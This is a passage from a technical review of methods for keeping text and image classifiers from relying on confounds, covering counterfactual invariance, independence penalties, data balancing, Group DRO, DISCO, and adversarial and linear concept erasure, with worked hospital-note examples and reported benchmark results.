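L_spur measures how strongly the classifier's weights align with the average difference between representations of the same class in different domains (here, hospitals). L_core measures the same alignment for the difference between classes within one domain. The formula penalises L_spur and rewards L_core. Adding L_spur would be of little use if minimising the worst-group loss already stopped a model from using the confound.

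The right target for the two hospitals depends on what the team wants to guard against. If it is concerned about a change in prevalence, following the evidence is enough, because accuracy stays at 90% and 60% whatever share of the patients at each hospital has the condition. Schrouff and colleagues also list f(X) ⊥ Z | Y as a fairness criterion, called equalised odds, and a team that wants patients at both hospitals to face the same error rates might accept the lower accuracy at A. A team that only wants its classifier to survive confounding shift would lose 15 points of overall accuracy by imposing this criterion and gain no extra protection, since following the evidence already protects against that shift.

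## Theory: when independence from the confound protects a model

How the data was generated determines whether a team should make predictions independent of the hospital, and in what sense. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) works this out for two common situations. Tan and colleagues and Schrouff and colleagues both build on its results.

Their definition of ignoring a confound is a thought experiment. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if the confound had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

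f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases of probability zero. For the two hospitals, this means that a patient's note would get the same prediction whether staff at A or staff at B had written it. Nobody ever sees both notes, so nobody can check the property directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of it that show up in ordinary data.

### Three parts of a text

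They split X into three parts. The Z-free part, X_Z^⊥, is everything the confound does not affect. The label-free part, X_Y^⊥, has no causal link to the label, though the confound may affect it. The entangled part, X_{Y∧Z}, has causal links to both the label and the confound. In the original two-hospital example, the medical evidence is Z-free and the templates are label-free. If hospital A runs better tests than hospital B, the evidence becomes entangled, because what a note reports then depends on both the patient's condition and the hospital.

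A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on the part of the input that the confound Z doesn't affect. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a part exists whenever the confound is discrete, as with hospitals. A developer usually can't identify this part in a text, but can work out how it must relate to the label and the confound.

That relation depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. A film reviewer's opinion shapes what they write, so a model that predicts the star rating from the review is predicting a cause from its effect. The confound might be the film's genre. When the label is how many readers voted a product review helpful, the text causes the label, because readers vote on what they have read. The confound might then be the review's sentiment, if "Bad shoes!" and "Great shoes!" should count as equally helpful.

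In either case, label and confound can be associated without one causing the other, through a shared cause or through selection. Product type would be a shared cause if book reviews were more positive than clothing reviews and also attracted more helpful votes. Selection could link genre to rating if a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews contained only the excellent horror films but most of the romantic comedies. Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious if the rest of the text carries no information about the label once we know the confound and the Z-free part.

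### Which independence follows

Their Theorem 3.2 gives the consequences for any counterfactually invariant predictor.

| How the data arose | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| The text causes the label, which shares a cause with the confound, and there is no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z |
| The text causes the label, and the association is purely spurious and due to selection alone | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

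The two hospitals illustrate the first row. A patient's condition produces the evidence, which is correct 75% of the time at either hospital. Among patients who have the condition, the evidence is therefore independent of the hospital, and so is any prediction based only on the evidence. Across all patients, however, these predictions are not independent of the hospital, because positive evidence is more common at A, where more patients have the condition.

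When the text causes the label, the pattern reverses. Suppose there are 500 book reviews, all positive, and 500 shoe reviews, all negative, and half of each are well written. Readers find 90% of the well-written book reviews helpful and 50% of the badly written ones. For shoe reviews, the figures are 50% and 10%. Writing quality is the Z-free part, and it is independent of sentiment (Z) because half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews are well written. A predictor that uses only writing quality therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z.

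Among the helpful reviews, however, quality and sentiment are related. Of the 350 helpful book reviews, 225 (64%) are well written, compared with 125 of the 150 helpful shoe reviews (83%). Readers are less likely to find a shoe review helpful, so one they did find helpful was probably well written. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and looking only at one value of it makes its causes appear related. Requiring f(X) ⊥ Z given Y here would penalize a model that judges reviews by their quality.

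Selection brings the within-label condition back. Suppose that sentiment has nothing to do with quality or helpfulness in the population, but that a review enters the dataset with a probability s(y, z) that depends on its label and sentiment. Write x for the review's quality. Among the included reviews with label y,

P(x, z | y, included) ∝ P(x | y) × P(z) s(y, z).

With y fixed, this is a term in x multiplied by a term in z, so quality and sentiment are independent within each label.

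### Two penalties

Veitch and colleagues turn the two kinds of independence into penalties using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. It searches a large family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between the two, and with a suitable family it is zero only if the distributions are identical. For a confound and a label with two values each, the penalties are

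marginal: MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0), P(f(X) | Z=1))

conditional: Σ_y MMD(P(f(X) | Z=0, Y=y), P(f(X) | Z=1, Y=y)).

The marginal penalty compares predictions for all of A's notes with those for all of B's. The conditional penalty compares predictions for A's positive notes with those for B's positive notes, and does the same for the negative notes. For each training batch, the developer estimates one of these penalties, multiplies it by a strength λ, and adds it to the ordinary loss. MMD is a convenient choice, but Veitch and colleagues note that any other way of enforcing the same independence, such as adversarial training, would also work in principle.

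The choice between the two penalties matters more. Suppose the team applies the marginal penalty to the original two-hospital data, where the label causes the text. The evidence rule incurs a large penalty because it labels 65% of A's notes positive and 35% of B's. A classifier given only the evidence can make those shares equal only by ignoring it. One that also uses the hospital can make them equal by labeling as positive every note from B with positive evidence, but only 54% of such notes from A. This gives 62% accuracy on the training data, the most that any classifier with equal shares can reach, compared with 75% for the evidence rule. The wrong penalty therefore lowers training accuracy by 13 points and rewards the model for using the hospital. Veitch and colleagues saw a similar effect in real product reviews, where the marginal penalty made models more sensitive to the confound in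 a task where the label causes the text.

### Independence is weaker than invariance

Counterfactual invariance implies independence, but a model can satisfy the independence condition without being invariant. One reason is that independence concerns whole distributions, while invariance concerns each individual text. In the better-tests example, a classifier could satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z given Y by following the evidence at B and going against it on a random 37.5% of the notes from A. Suppose a patient has the condition and would test positive at either hospital. The classifier would always label their note positive at B, but only 62.5% of the time at A. The error rates match across hospitals, but the prediction for this patient still depends on where they went.

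An unrecorded factor may also influence both the confound and the text, or the training data may lack some values of the confound. For example, a penalty computed on notes from hospitals A and B cannot test how the model handles a third hospital's templates.

Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of data in which nobody has intervened on the confound. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) extends their analysis to other causal graphs and describes conditional independence as one of the few testable implications of invariance.

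Independence within each label is still useful without invariance. Tan and colleagues show why in a short calculation. If predictions are independent of Z given Y, the share of examples that receive the prediction ŷ is

P(f(X)=ŷ) = Σ_y P(f(X)=ŷ | Y=y) P(Y=y).

The final expression for accuracy does not contain P(Y|Z), the quantity that changes in a confounding shift. Accuracy therefore stays the same after the shift, as long as the overall share of positives and the kind of notes in each group do too. The calculation uses only the independence, so it also applies to the randomised classifier above, which is 60% accurate whatever the prevalences at the two hospitals. Independence guarantees steady accuracy but not high accuracy, since a classifier that gives every note the same label also satisfies it.

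### The shifts that the theory covers

Theorem 4.2 of Veitch and colleagues gives conditions under which the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant predictor on new data. The causal relationships and the overall share of each label must stay fixed, but the shared cause of label and confound, or the rule by which examples entered the dataset, may change. In the hospital example, the number of positive notes from each hospital may change if the overall share of positives stays the same.

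When the label causes the text, the proof needs only Bayes' rule. The best invariant predictor estimates the probability of the label from the Z-free part:

P(Y | X_Z^⊥) ∝ P(X_Z^⊥ | Y) P(Y).

The first factor on the right is part of the fixed causal process, and the second is fixed by assumption, so the best prediction doesn't change.

When the text causes the label, the theorem requires a purely spurious association. It also requires that the association come either from selection alone or from a shared cause alone. If a shared cause U is responsible, its effect must add to that of the Z-free part:

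Y = g(X_Z^⊥) + h(U) + noise.

The book and shoe reviews meet this condition, since good writing raises the chance of a helpful vote by 40 points for both. If long reviews were helpful for books but annoying for shoes, a change in the mix of products would change how length relates to helpfulness, and no model trained on the old mix could have learned the new relationship. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) makes the same point about missing causes in general. Even if the process that produces the label stays the same, the label's relation to the observed causes can change whenever unobserved causes become more or less common alongside the observed ones.

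The theorem does not cover cases where a hospital adopts new templates or a condition becomes rarer everywhere. It also does not compare invariant predictors with non-invariant ones.

### Where invariance and worst-case robustness part

Suppose we know only that the new data will differ from the training data in one of the permitted ways, and we want the predictor with the lowest loss in the worst such case. Veitch and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.4 that this predictor need not be the best invariant one.

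Their counterexample has a single feature, X = AND(Y, Z), which equals 1 only when the label Y and the confound Z are both 1. In any population, the label is therefore 1 whenever the feature is 1. But an invariant predictor can't use the feature, because when the label is 1, switching the confound from 1 to 0 changes the feature. It has to assign every example the same probability, the overall share of positives. A predictor that assigns probability 1 when the feature is 1, and that same constant otherwise, does better in any population where the feature is sometimes 1.

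The better-tests example is a more realistic case. Suppose the notes contain only the evidence and the hospital's templates. The evidence is right for 90% of patients at A and 60% at B, so at least 30% of patients would get correct evidence at A and misleading evidence at B. For patients with the condition, full invariance would therefore require a positive note from A to get the same score as a negative note from B. At least half of patients would get correct evidence at both hospitals, so a positive note from A must also get the same score as a positive note from B. The same reasoning for patients without the condition shows that negative notes from A must get this score too, so the classifier would score all four kinds of note the same and be useless.

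| Aim, with half the patients at each hospital having the condition | Best accuracy at A | Best accuracy at B |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual invariance | 50% | 50% |
| f(X) ⊥ Z given Y | 60% | 60% |
| Highest worst-group accuracy | 90% | 60% |

The classifier in the last row follows the evidence everywhere. It beats the invariant predictor at both hospitals and under any prevalence shift that keeps the overall share of positives at one half. It is the better choice for a team that wants robustness to shifts, although it fails the test that defines deconfounding.

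The two aims coincide if the association is purely spurious and every value of the confound occurs with more than one label, because an adversary could then reverse any gain from the label-free part. A predictor that gains accuracy from the templates when A has more positive notes than B must lose accuracy when A has fewer, just as the hospital rule falls from 80% to 20% in the original example. Ignoring the templates therefore gives the best worst-case performance.

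This worst case is similar but not identical to the objective of Group DRO, which is the loss in the single worst group. When the label causes the text, the overall share of positives is fixed, so the worst permitted population puts all the positive examples at the hospital where the model has the higher loss on positives, and all the negatives at the hospital where it has the higher loss on negatives. The loss on this population is the average of those two group losses, weighted by the shares of the two labels, so it can't exceed the loss in the worst group.

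*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives a similar counterexample for methods that look for stable features across environments. The first feature always matches the label when a second feature is 0, but differs from it with probability p < 1/2 when the second feature is 1. The environments differ in what determines the second feature. The invariant predictor cannot use either feature, so it always predicts 50% and has a mean squared error of 0.25. A classifier that relies on the first feature has a mean squared error of at most p(1 − p) in every environment, which is 0.09 for p = 0.1.

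### Four graphs for joint balancing

Joint balancing does not require the predictions to be independent of the confound, so whether the resulting model ignores it depends entirely on the data. Schrouff and colleagues use the same three-part split of X to compare four causal graphs and build a dataset for each.

| Data, after joint balancing | Accuracy on balanced training distribution | Accuracy with no association | Worst-group accuracy | Equalised-odds gap |
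|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, label causes image | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Reviews, text causes label | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Digits with a second attribute | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Digits with an entangled colour | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

The last three columns are for test data with no association between label and confound. The equalised-odds gap is the difference in the model's average output between the two values of the confound, computed within each label and then averaged over the labels. It is zero if the model's average output within each label is the same for both values.

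The first row is the digit task in which balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.38 to 0.84. The digit's size class causes the shape in the image, and the confound affects only the coloured strip. A linear classifier could predict the strip's colour from the network's representation with 99.6% accuracy before balancing, but only 48.6% afterwards, which is chance. Balancing the data was enough here to stop the network from storing the confound, without any penalty or erasure.

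For the second row, Schrouff and colleagues added artificial endings to common words in Amazon reviews and linked them to a hidden cause that also altered the helpfulness label. After balancing, accuracy was steady but low, at 0.57 on the balanced distribution and 0.58 on the test data. A model trained on data with only the labels balanced scored 0.66 on its own distribution, but 0.56 on the test data and 0.09 in the worst group. The theory predicts this kind of weakness because balancing requires, among other conditions, that the Z-free part not depend on the confound within a label. This condition usually fails when the text causes the label, as with the 64% and 83% of helpful reviews that were well written.

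The third row adds a green cross to the digit images. The cross appeared on one side in 80% of the images with one label and on the other side in 90% of the images with the other label. The team balanced label against strip colour but not against the cross's position. The model then used the cross, and its accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.65 when the cross no longer predicted the label. Balancing had the effect on strip colour that its formula guarantees, but it does not protect a model from an attribute left out of the balancing.

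The fourth row shows the task described earlier, in which the strip's colour depends on the label and confound together. One colour never appears with label 1 in training, so a model can learn to answer 0 whenever it sees that colour. This would explain the worst-group accuracy of 0.00.

### How balancing can interfere with a penalty

Balancing and penalties both aim to weaken the influence of Z. Whether combining them helps depends on the graph, because balancing can change relationships other than the one between the label and the confound.

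In the book and shoe example, half the book reviews and half the shoe reviews are well written before balancing. There are 350 helpful and 150 unhelpful book reviews, and 150 helpful and 350 unhelpful shoe reviews. Joint balancing gives each review in the groups of 350 a weight of 0.25/0.35 ≈ 0.71, and each review in the groups of 150 a weight of 0.25/0.15 ≈ 1.67. The 225 well-written, helpful book reviews then count as about 161, and the 25 well-written, unhelpful ones as about 42. Well-written reviews therefore make up about 40% of the book reviews by weight, and the same calculation gives about 60% for shoes.

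Balancing has thus removed the association between sentiment and helpfulness and created one between sentiment and writing quality. In the notation of Schrouff and colleagues, where Q is the balanced distribution and P the original one,

Q(X_Z^⊥ | Z) = Σ_y P(X_Z^⊥ | Z, Y=y) P(Y=y),

which generally varies with Z when the text causes the label. A marginal penalty on the original data would have left the model free to use quality. On the balanced data, the same penalty discourages it from doing so.

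Their experiment with Amazon reviews supports this. On the original data, medium and strong marginal penalties made accuracy nearly constant across strengths of association. On the balanced data, medium penalties made it less constant, and accuracy was lower overall at similar penalty strengths. For this graph, Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty without balancing the data.

When the label causes the input and there is no second attribute, the conditional penalty doesn't conflict with balancing, because the independence it enforces holds both before and after balancing. In the simplest digit task, adding the penalty to balanced data changed little, because balancing had already solved the problem. With the entangled colour, a penalty of medium strength markedly improved worst-group accuracy. With the green cross, adding the penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on the test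 data to chance, while accuracy on the balanced distribution levelled off. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the penalised model relied on the cross alone.

### A weaker guarantee and a more flexible penalty

*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2026) replaces full invariance with a weaker property that conditional independence guarantees. Its causal model covers only cases where the label causes the input. The model distinguishes two kinds of attribute. Some share a cause with the label or are linked to it by selection. Others are mediators, which the label affects and which in turn affect the input, such as the chest tube used to treat a collapsed lung. Both kinds belong to the set of unwanted attributes, B, except for any mediator that the developer decides is a reliable clue.

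They compare the predictions for two label values, y₀ and y₁, and split the difference into a stable effect that reaches the input directly, an indirect effect through the mediators, and a spurious effect through the other attributes. A predictor is causally stable if the indirect and spurious effects are both zero. If the model has the assumed causal structure and f(X) ⊥ B given Y, both effects vanish. For the spurious effect, the proof takes one line. Summing over the values b of the non-mediating attributes,

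Σ_b P(ŷ | y₁, b) [P(b | y₀) − P(b | y₁)] = P(ŷ | y₁) [1 − 1] = 0,

because independence lets us replace P(ŷ | y₁, b) with P(ŷ | y₁) and take it out of the sum. This is a statement about averages over patients, so it avoids the gap between distributions and individual cases by asking for less.

The guarantee also requires every attribute value to occur with every label, however rarely. If all the waterbirds in a dataset appear over water, the data can't show whether a model should use the bird or the water.

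MMD in the form above suits attributes with a few discrete values. Kavak and colleagues instead use conditional distance correlation, which also works for continuous attributes such as age or the angle of a light. For each reference example, it gives the most weight to examples with similar labels and measures whether pairs of these that are far apart in the attribute also tend to be far apart in the model's predictions, after subtracting the average distances. Averaged over reference examples, the result is zero in theory only if predictions and attributes are independent given the label. Direct calculation for a batch of n examples needs memory proportional to n³. One version, DISCO_m, uses only a sample of the reference points, while sDISCO rearranges the sums to compute the exact value with memory proportional to n².

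Kavak and colleagues tested both on six datasets. Three of them allow a comparison with Group DRO and conditional MMD.

| Method | Waterbirds (balanced accuracy) | FairFace (balanced accuracy) | MNLI (worst-group accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.730 | 0.744 | 0.616 |
| Conditional MMD | 0.853 | 0.824 | 0.627 |
| Group DRO | 0.865 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| DISCO_m | 0.867 | 0.860 | 0.751 |
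| sDISCO | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.760 |

Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The FairFace task is to predict the sex that annotators assigned to a face, with skin tone as the confound. The MNLI task is to predict how one sentence relates logically to another, with negation words as the confound. CIRCE, another penalty on conditional dependence, scored highest on Waterbirds, at 0.894. A version of DISCO scored highest on each of the three remaining datasets. On images of simple shapes with a continuous target, for example, DISCO_m raised the share of variance explained from 0.42 to 0.69, compared with 0.76 for a network trained on unbiased data.

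Group DRO does not aim for independence, yet it scored within two percentage points of the better DISCO version on all three datasets in the table. On MNLI the gap was about half a point, which is smaller than the spread between runs. Conditional MMD has the same target as DISCO but scored 13 points lower than sDISCO on MNLI. How well a penalty works in training can evidently matter more than whether a method targets independence or worst-group performance, and the theorems do not cover this. The sDISCO figures come from the final version of the paper, which corrects an error in the earlier code. The correction raised most of sDISCO's scores, including one from 0.69 to 0.77 on a task about the direction of a face.

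### The graph is an assumption

To use these results, a developer has to decide which graph applies, and usually can't tell from the records of text, label and confound alone. We can write any joint distribution of the three as P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Y,Z), as if the label came before the text, or as P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X,Z), as if the text came before the label. Both fit the data equally well.

How the data were produced sometimes shows whether the label or the text came first. MNLI's annotators were told to write sentences to fit a given label, so the label came first. Clinical notes are less clear because the order depends on what Y represents. If Y is the patient's condition, it causes what the doctor writes, but if Y is the verdict of an annotator who read the note, the text causes the label. The same 2,000 notes could therefore require the conditional penalty under one reading and the marginal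 penalty under the other. If the text came first, a developer must also know whether the association comes from a shared cause or from selection, and the theorem gives no condition for data with both.

The graphs also omit some variables and relationships. Veitch and colleagues say their main limitation is the assumption that the Z-free part has no link to the confound beyond those in the graph. Suppose hospital A treats older patients, and older patients with the condition have clearer symptoms. Symptom clarity is then correlated with the hospital through age, although the hospital doesn't affect it. A penalty would remove this difference as if the hospital had caused it, and so discard useful evidence. Unrecorded confounds cause the opposite problem. Kavak and colleagues acknowledge that a model can satisfy their condition for every recorded attribute and still be biased by a missing one.

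Schrouff and colleagues tried to infer the right graph from how different corrections fail. The task was detecting blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where about half the women but only 7% of the men are blond. Balancing hair colour against gender raised worst-group accuracy from 0.31 to 0.67. Starting from a network pretrained on a large image collection raised it further, to 0.73, but the equalised-odds gap barely moved, so a poor representation did not seem to be the main problem. When they then trained on the original data with the conditional penalty, the gap fell from 0.24 to 0.001, which is almost perfect independence, but worst-group accuracy averaged only 0.15 and varied widely between runs.

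Assuming that hair colour causes the image, they took this pattern as a sign of another confound. They found no obvious candidate among the dataset's other recorded attributes, and suggested that several small effects or an unrecorded attribute might be responsible. As a next step, they proposed a method that controls for all the recorded attributes at once, but this would not help if the confound is unrecorded.

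## Controlled experiments with one known confound

The blond-hair task shows how hard it is to diagnose a failure when nobody knows what is confounding the data. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose a task with an obvious confound, or plant one themselves, and measure how a method deals with it. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) took the first approach in *Topics to Avoid*, which aimed to "demote" the confound in a classifier that identifies a writer's native language from their English writing. Learners leave traces of their first language in their prepositions and articles, for example, but a Finn is also more likely than other people to mention Finland. A classifier can therefore do well by looking for country names, without learning anything about style.

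### Topic as a half-known confound

Kumar and colleagues trained a plain classifier to identify which of ten native languages a Reddit user spoke, using about 260,000 posts from forums about Europe. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The classifier was right on 52.5% of new posts from the same forums, but on only 25.7% of posts from unrelated forums.

To test whether topic was responsible, they gave every word a log-odds score for each language, which measures how overrepresented the word is in posts by that language's speakers. Most of the highest-scoring words were about places and politics, such as "helsinki" for Finnish and "merkel" for German. Masking the top 20 words for each language in the test posts cut accuracy on the European forums from 52.5% to 32.8%.

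Nobody had recorded the topic of each post, so Kumar and colleagues estimated it from the same scores. For a post with words w₁, …, w_n and a language k, they computed

t_k ∝ Π_i p(w_i | k), where p(w | k) ∝ σ(score of w for k),

and σ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is a list of ten numbers that add up to 1 and describe how strongly the post's vocabulary points to each language. This puts the study between the "known" and "unknown" categories that other papers use. The researchers named the kind of confound in advance, but had to estimate its value for every example.

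The estimate comes from words that predict the label, so it can't distinguish topical words from traces of the writer's native language. The top words for German include "also", perhaps because German has its own "also", which means "so". A model that learns to ignore all the words used in the estimate would lose that clue too.

### How adversarial removal works

Adversarial removal uses three networks. An encoder h turns the text into a representation, a classifier c predicts the label from it, and an adversary predicts the confound from it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the standard version. The adversary minimises its own loss, L(adv(h(x)), z), while the encoder and classifier minimise

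L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z).

The minus sign rewards the encoder for producing representations from which the adversary predicts badly, and λ sets the size of the reward.

Developers usually train all three networks together with a gradient reversal layer. A neural network learns from gradients, which pass backwards through it and determine how each part should change to reduce the loss. The reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the adversary, passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary therefore gets better at predicting the confound, while the encoder changes in ways that make that prediction worse.

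Adversarial training against a confound is difficult. When Kumar and colleagues applied gradient reversal to student essays by speakers of eleven languages, accuracy was 12.7%, barely above the 9.1% expected from guessing. They suspect that the method works better for confounds with a few categories than for confounds represented as a list of proportions. But *BLIND* (2022), which presents a way to reduce bias without demographic labels, also reports that adversarial training was too unstable to use as a baseline.

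Kumar and colleagues instead trained the networks in turns. They first trained the encoder and classifier in the ordinary way, and then repeated two phases:

1. In topic training, they froze the encoder and trained an adversary to predict the topic estimate t.
2. In topic forgetting, they froze the adversary and trained the encoder and classifier to minimise CE(c(h(x)), y) + CE(adv(h(x)), U), where CE is cross-entropy loss and U = (1/K, …, 1/K) gives each of the K topics the same probability.

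The second term in the forgetting phase is smallest when the adversary assigns equal probability to each value of the confound for every post. Maximising the adversary's loss would be a worse target, because if the adversary is reliably wrong about a two-valued confound, flipping its predictions recovers the confound.

Training against a single adversary did not remove the topic information from the encoder. The adversary's output was uniform after each forgetting phase, but as soon as Kumar and colleagues retrained it, it could predict the topics accurately again, because the encoder had kept the information in a different form. They therefore trained a new adversary in every round, kept all the old ones, and picked one at random for each step of the forgetting phase. Changing the form of the topic information then does little to hide it if an adversary from an earlier round can still detect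 it.

### Less reliance on topic, with mixed results

The essays answered eight different prompts. Kumar and colleagues held out one prompt at a time and averaged accuracy over the eight held-out sets.

| Model | Essays, familiar prompts | Essays, unseen prompts | Reddit, European forums | Reddit, unrelated forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 62.0% | 58.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Pool of adversaries, log-odds topics | 61.9% | 60.4% | 48.8% | 22.9% |
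| Pool of adversaries, topics from a standard topic model | 59.1% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 21.9% |
| Gradient reversal, log-odds topics | 12.7% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 15.7% |
| Linear model using only features of style | 55.3% | 50.9% | 21.2% | 18.5% |

On the essays, the new method gained 2.1 points on unseen prompts and lost almost nothing on familiar ones. On Reddit, it lost 3.7 points on the European forums and 2.8 on the unrelated ones, which were supposed to show its advantage. The test set of unrelated posts has about 32,000 examples, so a fall of 2.8 points is much too large to be sampling error. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their model generalises better, but their Reddit results contradict this, even though their essay results support it.

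The adversarially trained Reddit model did rely less on topic, though. Masking the 200 highest-scoring words for each language lowered the plain classifier's score by 24.0 points on the European forums and 7.0 on the unrelated ones, compared with 16.9 and 2.5 points for the adversarially trained model. The plain classifier gave the most attention to names of countries, languages and peoples, while the adversarially trained model gave the most to words like "the", "in" and "to", which learners often misuse. In a second analysis, based on gradients, "greece", "romania" and "finland" were still among the adversarially trained model's most influential words, so the reduction was only partial.

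Topic was still useful on the unrelated forums, so accuracy there could fall even as reliance on topic fell. Masking just 20 words per language lowered the plain classifier's accuracy on those forums by 4.7 points, which suggests that the words had been helping. Finns presumably mention Finland when discussing other subjects too, only less often. Topic therefore resembles the chest tube more than the hospital, since it is partly a consequence of the label and keeps some of its predictive value in new places. Researchers have to measure whether a model has stopped using Z separately from whether it has become more accurate elsewhere.

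Kumar and colleagues also trained a plain classifier on Reddit posts with the top 20 words per language already masked. This simpler method taught style about as well as adversarial training did. The plain classifier scored 38.7% on masked posts from the European forums and 21.9% on masked posts from the unrelated ones. The adversarially trained model scored 38.7% and 21.6% on the same posts.

All the alternatives in the study were ways of avoiding the topic confound, and none was a general robustness method such as JTT. The study therefore provides evidence on how deconfounding compares with ordinary training, but not on whether general robustness training would have done better.

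### What an adversary leaves behind

Elazar and Goldberg had already found that an adversary's failure is poor evidence of removal. They trained models on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether a tweet mentions another user. They wanted to remove information about the author's race, gender and age, with race inferred from dialect and location. They balanced the data so that each attribute was unrelated to the task and a random guess at the attribute would be right half the time.

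During adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, which they call an attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's representations. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy after ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
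|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some information in every case, but very little for gender and age. A plausible reason for the gap between adversary and attacker is that the adversary trains against an encoder that is still changing, whereas the attacker trains on a fixed one. Kumar and colleagues later ran into the same problem.

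Making the adversary stronger helped only a little. With five adversaries at once, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task fell from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the model couldn't learn the main task. Raising λ to 5 also prevented the model from learning sentiment, and its accuracy stayed at 50%.

Elazar and Goldberg also ran a version in which 80% of the tweets with one sentiment, and 20% of those with the other, came from one racial group, the same proportions as in the two-hospital example. The attacker's accuracy was 73.5% after ordinary training, 60.6% with one adversary and 58.6% with five. They trained and tested this attacker on balanced tweets. This precaution is important because, in the two-hospital example, a representation that holds only the medical evidence still lets an attacker identify the hospital 65% of the time on the original data. An auditor who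 expected 50% would call this a leak, and a method could reduce the figure to 50% only by damaging the evidence.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that this conflict is unavoidable for linear methods. Suppose the average representation depends only on the label, and is m₁ for positive notes and m₀ for negative notes at both hospitals. No linear attacker can then learn anything about the hospital among notes with the same label. But the average over all notes from A differs from the average over all notes from B by

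(0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀) − (0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀) = 0.6(m₁ − m₀).

This is zero only if m₁ = m₀, in which case the average representation no longer distinguishes the labels. When label and confound are associated, a developer who wants to keep a linear signal for the task must choose between closing the leak overall and closing it within labels. The paper tested LEACE on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. In all four models, information about the unwanted attribute remained within labels, and the overall and within-label audits differed more when the two attributes were more strongly associated.

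Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned how much the leftover information matters. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, they repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the attackers on new data. After adversarial training, an attacker identified gender with 53.7% accuracy on tweets from the same collection by people who were not in the training set. Its accuracy was 52.6% on a new sample of tweets by 100 people and 49.3% on hotel reviews, neither significantly different from guessing. The results for age were similar, except that accuracy on blogs was 55.1%.

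Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had mostly learned patterns specific to one collection of tweets. But the attackers trained on the ordinary model's representations generalised just as badly, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training had removed a stable trace of gender or age, and there may have been none to remove. Barrett and colleagues also didn't revisit race, for which Elazar and Goldberg's attacker reached 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

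Information about race survives other methods too. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) compared erasure methods on tweets from the same source, using representations from the language model BERT. After fine-tuning for the task, the most effective earlier method still left race recoverable at 12 points above chance for mentions and 13 for sentiment. Their method, which reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence in many small steps, brought the best of several attackers down to about chance. It lost little task accuracy when it could use the task labels. In a separate test without those labels, it lost more accuracy as they strengthened the association between race and sentiment. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes adversarial training as often incomplete and sometimes unstable.

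### Information that a model has but does not use

A successful attacker shows that the representation contains the confound, but the classifier on top may ignore it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, make this objection to Elazar and Goldberg, and measure use with a spuriousness score:

ψ = |1 − Acc(S_min) / Acc*(S_min)|.

S_min contains the examples that go against the usual association, such as negative notes from hospital A and positive notes from hospital B. Acc is the model's accuracy on them, and Acc* is the accuracy of a clean model, which is trained on examples that all share one value of the confound. In the two-hospital example, the evidence rule is 75% accurate on these notes and scores 0, while the hospital rule gets them all wrong and scores 1.

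Adversarial training also did badly by this measure. On MNLI, with negation words as the confound, the score was lower than with ordinary training but still well above zero. On tweets like those Elazar and Goldberg used, adversarial training made no significant difference. When Kumar, Tan and Sharma began with a clean MNLI classifier that hardly used negation, adversarial training made the classifier start using it.

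Their theoretical explanation is that the adversary's accuracy can't distinguish good representations from bad ones. They construct a case in which one representation has lost the confound and another has kept part of it, but an adversary does equally badly on both. The second representation gives the main classifier a larger margin (the distance from its decision boundary to the closest examples), so the combined training objective favours it under the conditions of their proof.

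They also tested INLP, which repeatedly deletes the directions a linear classifier uses to predict the confound. When negation and the label were correlated, INLP eventually reduced clean MNLI classifiers to guessing. The same failure left the two-number representation of the hospital notes empty.

Stopping INLP earlier caused a different problem: it could make the classifier more sensitive to the confound. In one experiment, the task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the researchers had lengthened the sentences that contained them. They could then add or remove the extra length and measure how the prediction changed. In one setting, length and label agreed in 80% of sentences. At the point where INLP began to lower the classifier's accuracy, which is a common signal to stop, changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before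 INLP.

### Changing one token and watching the prediction

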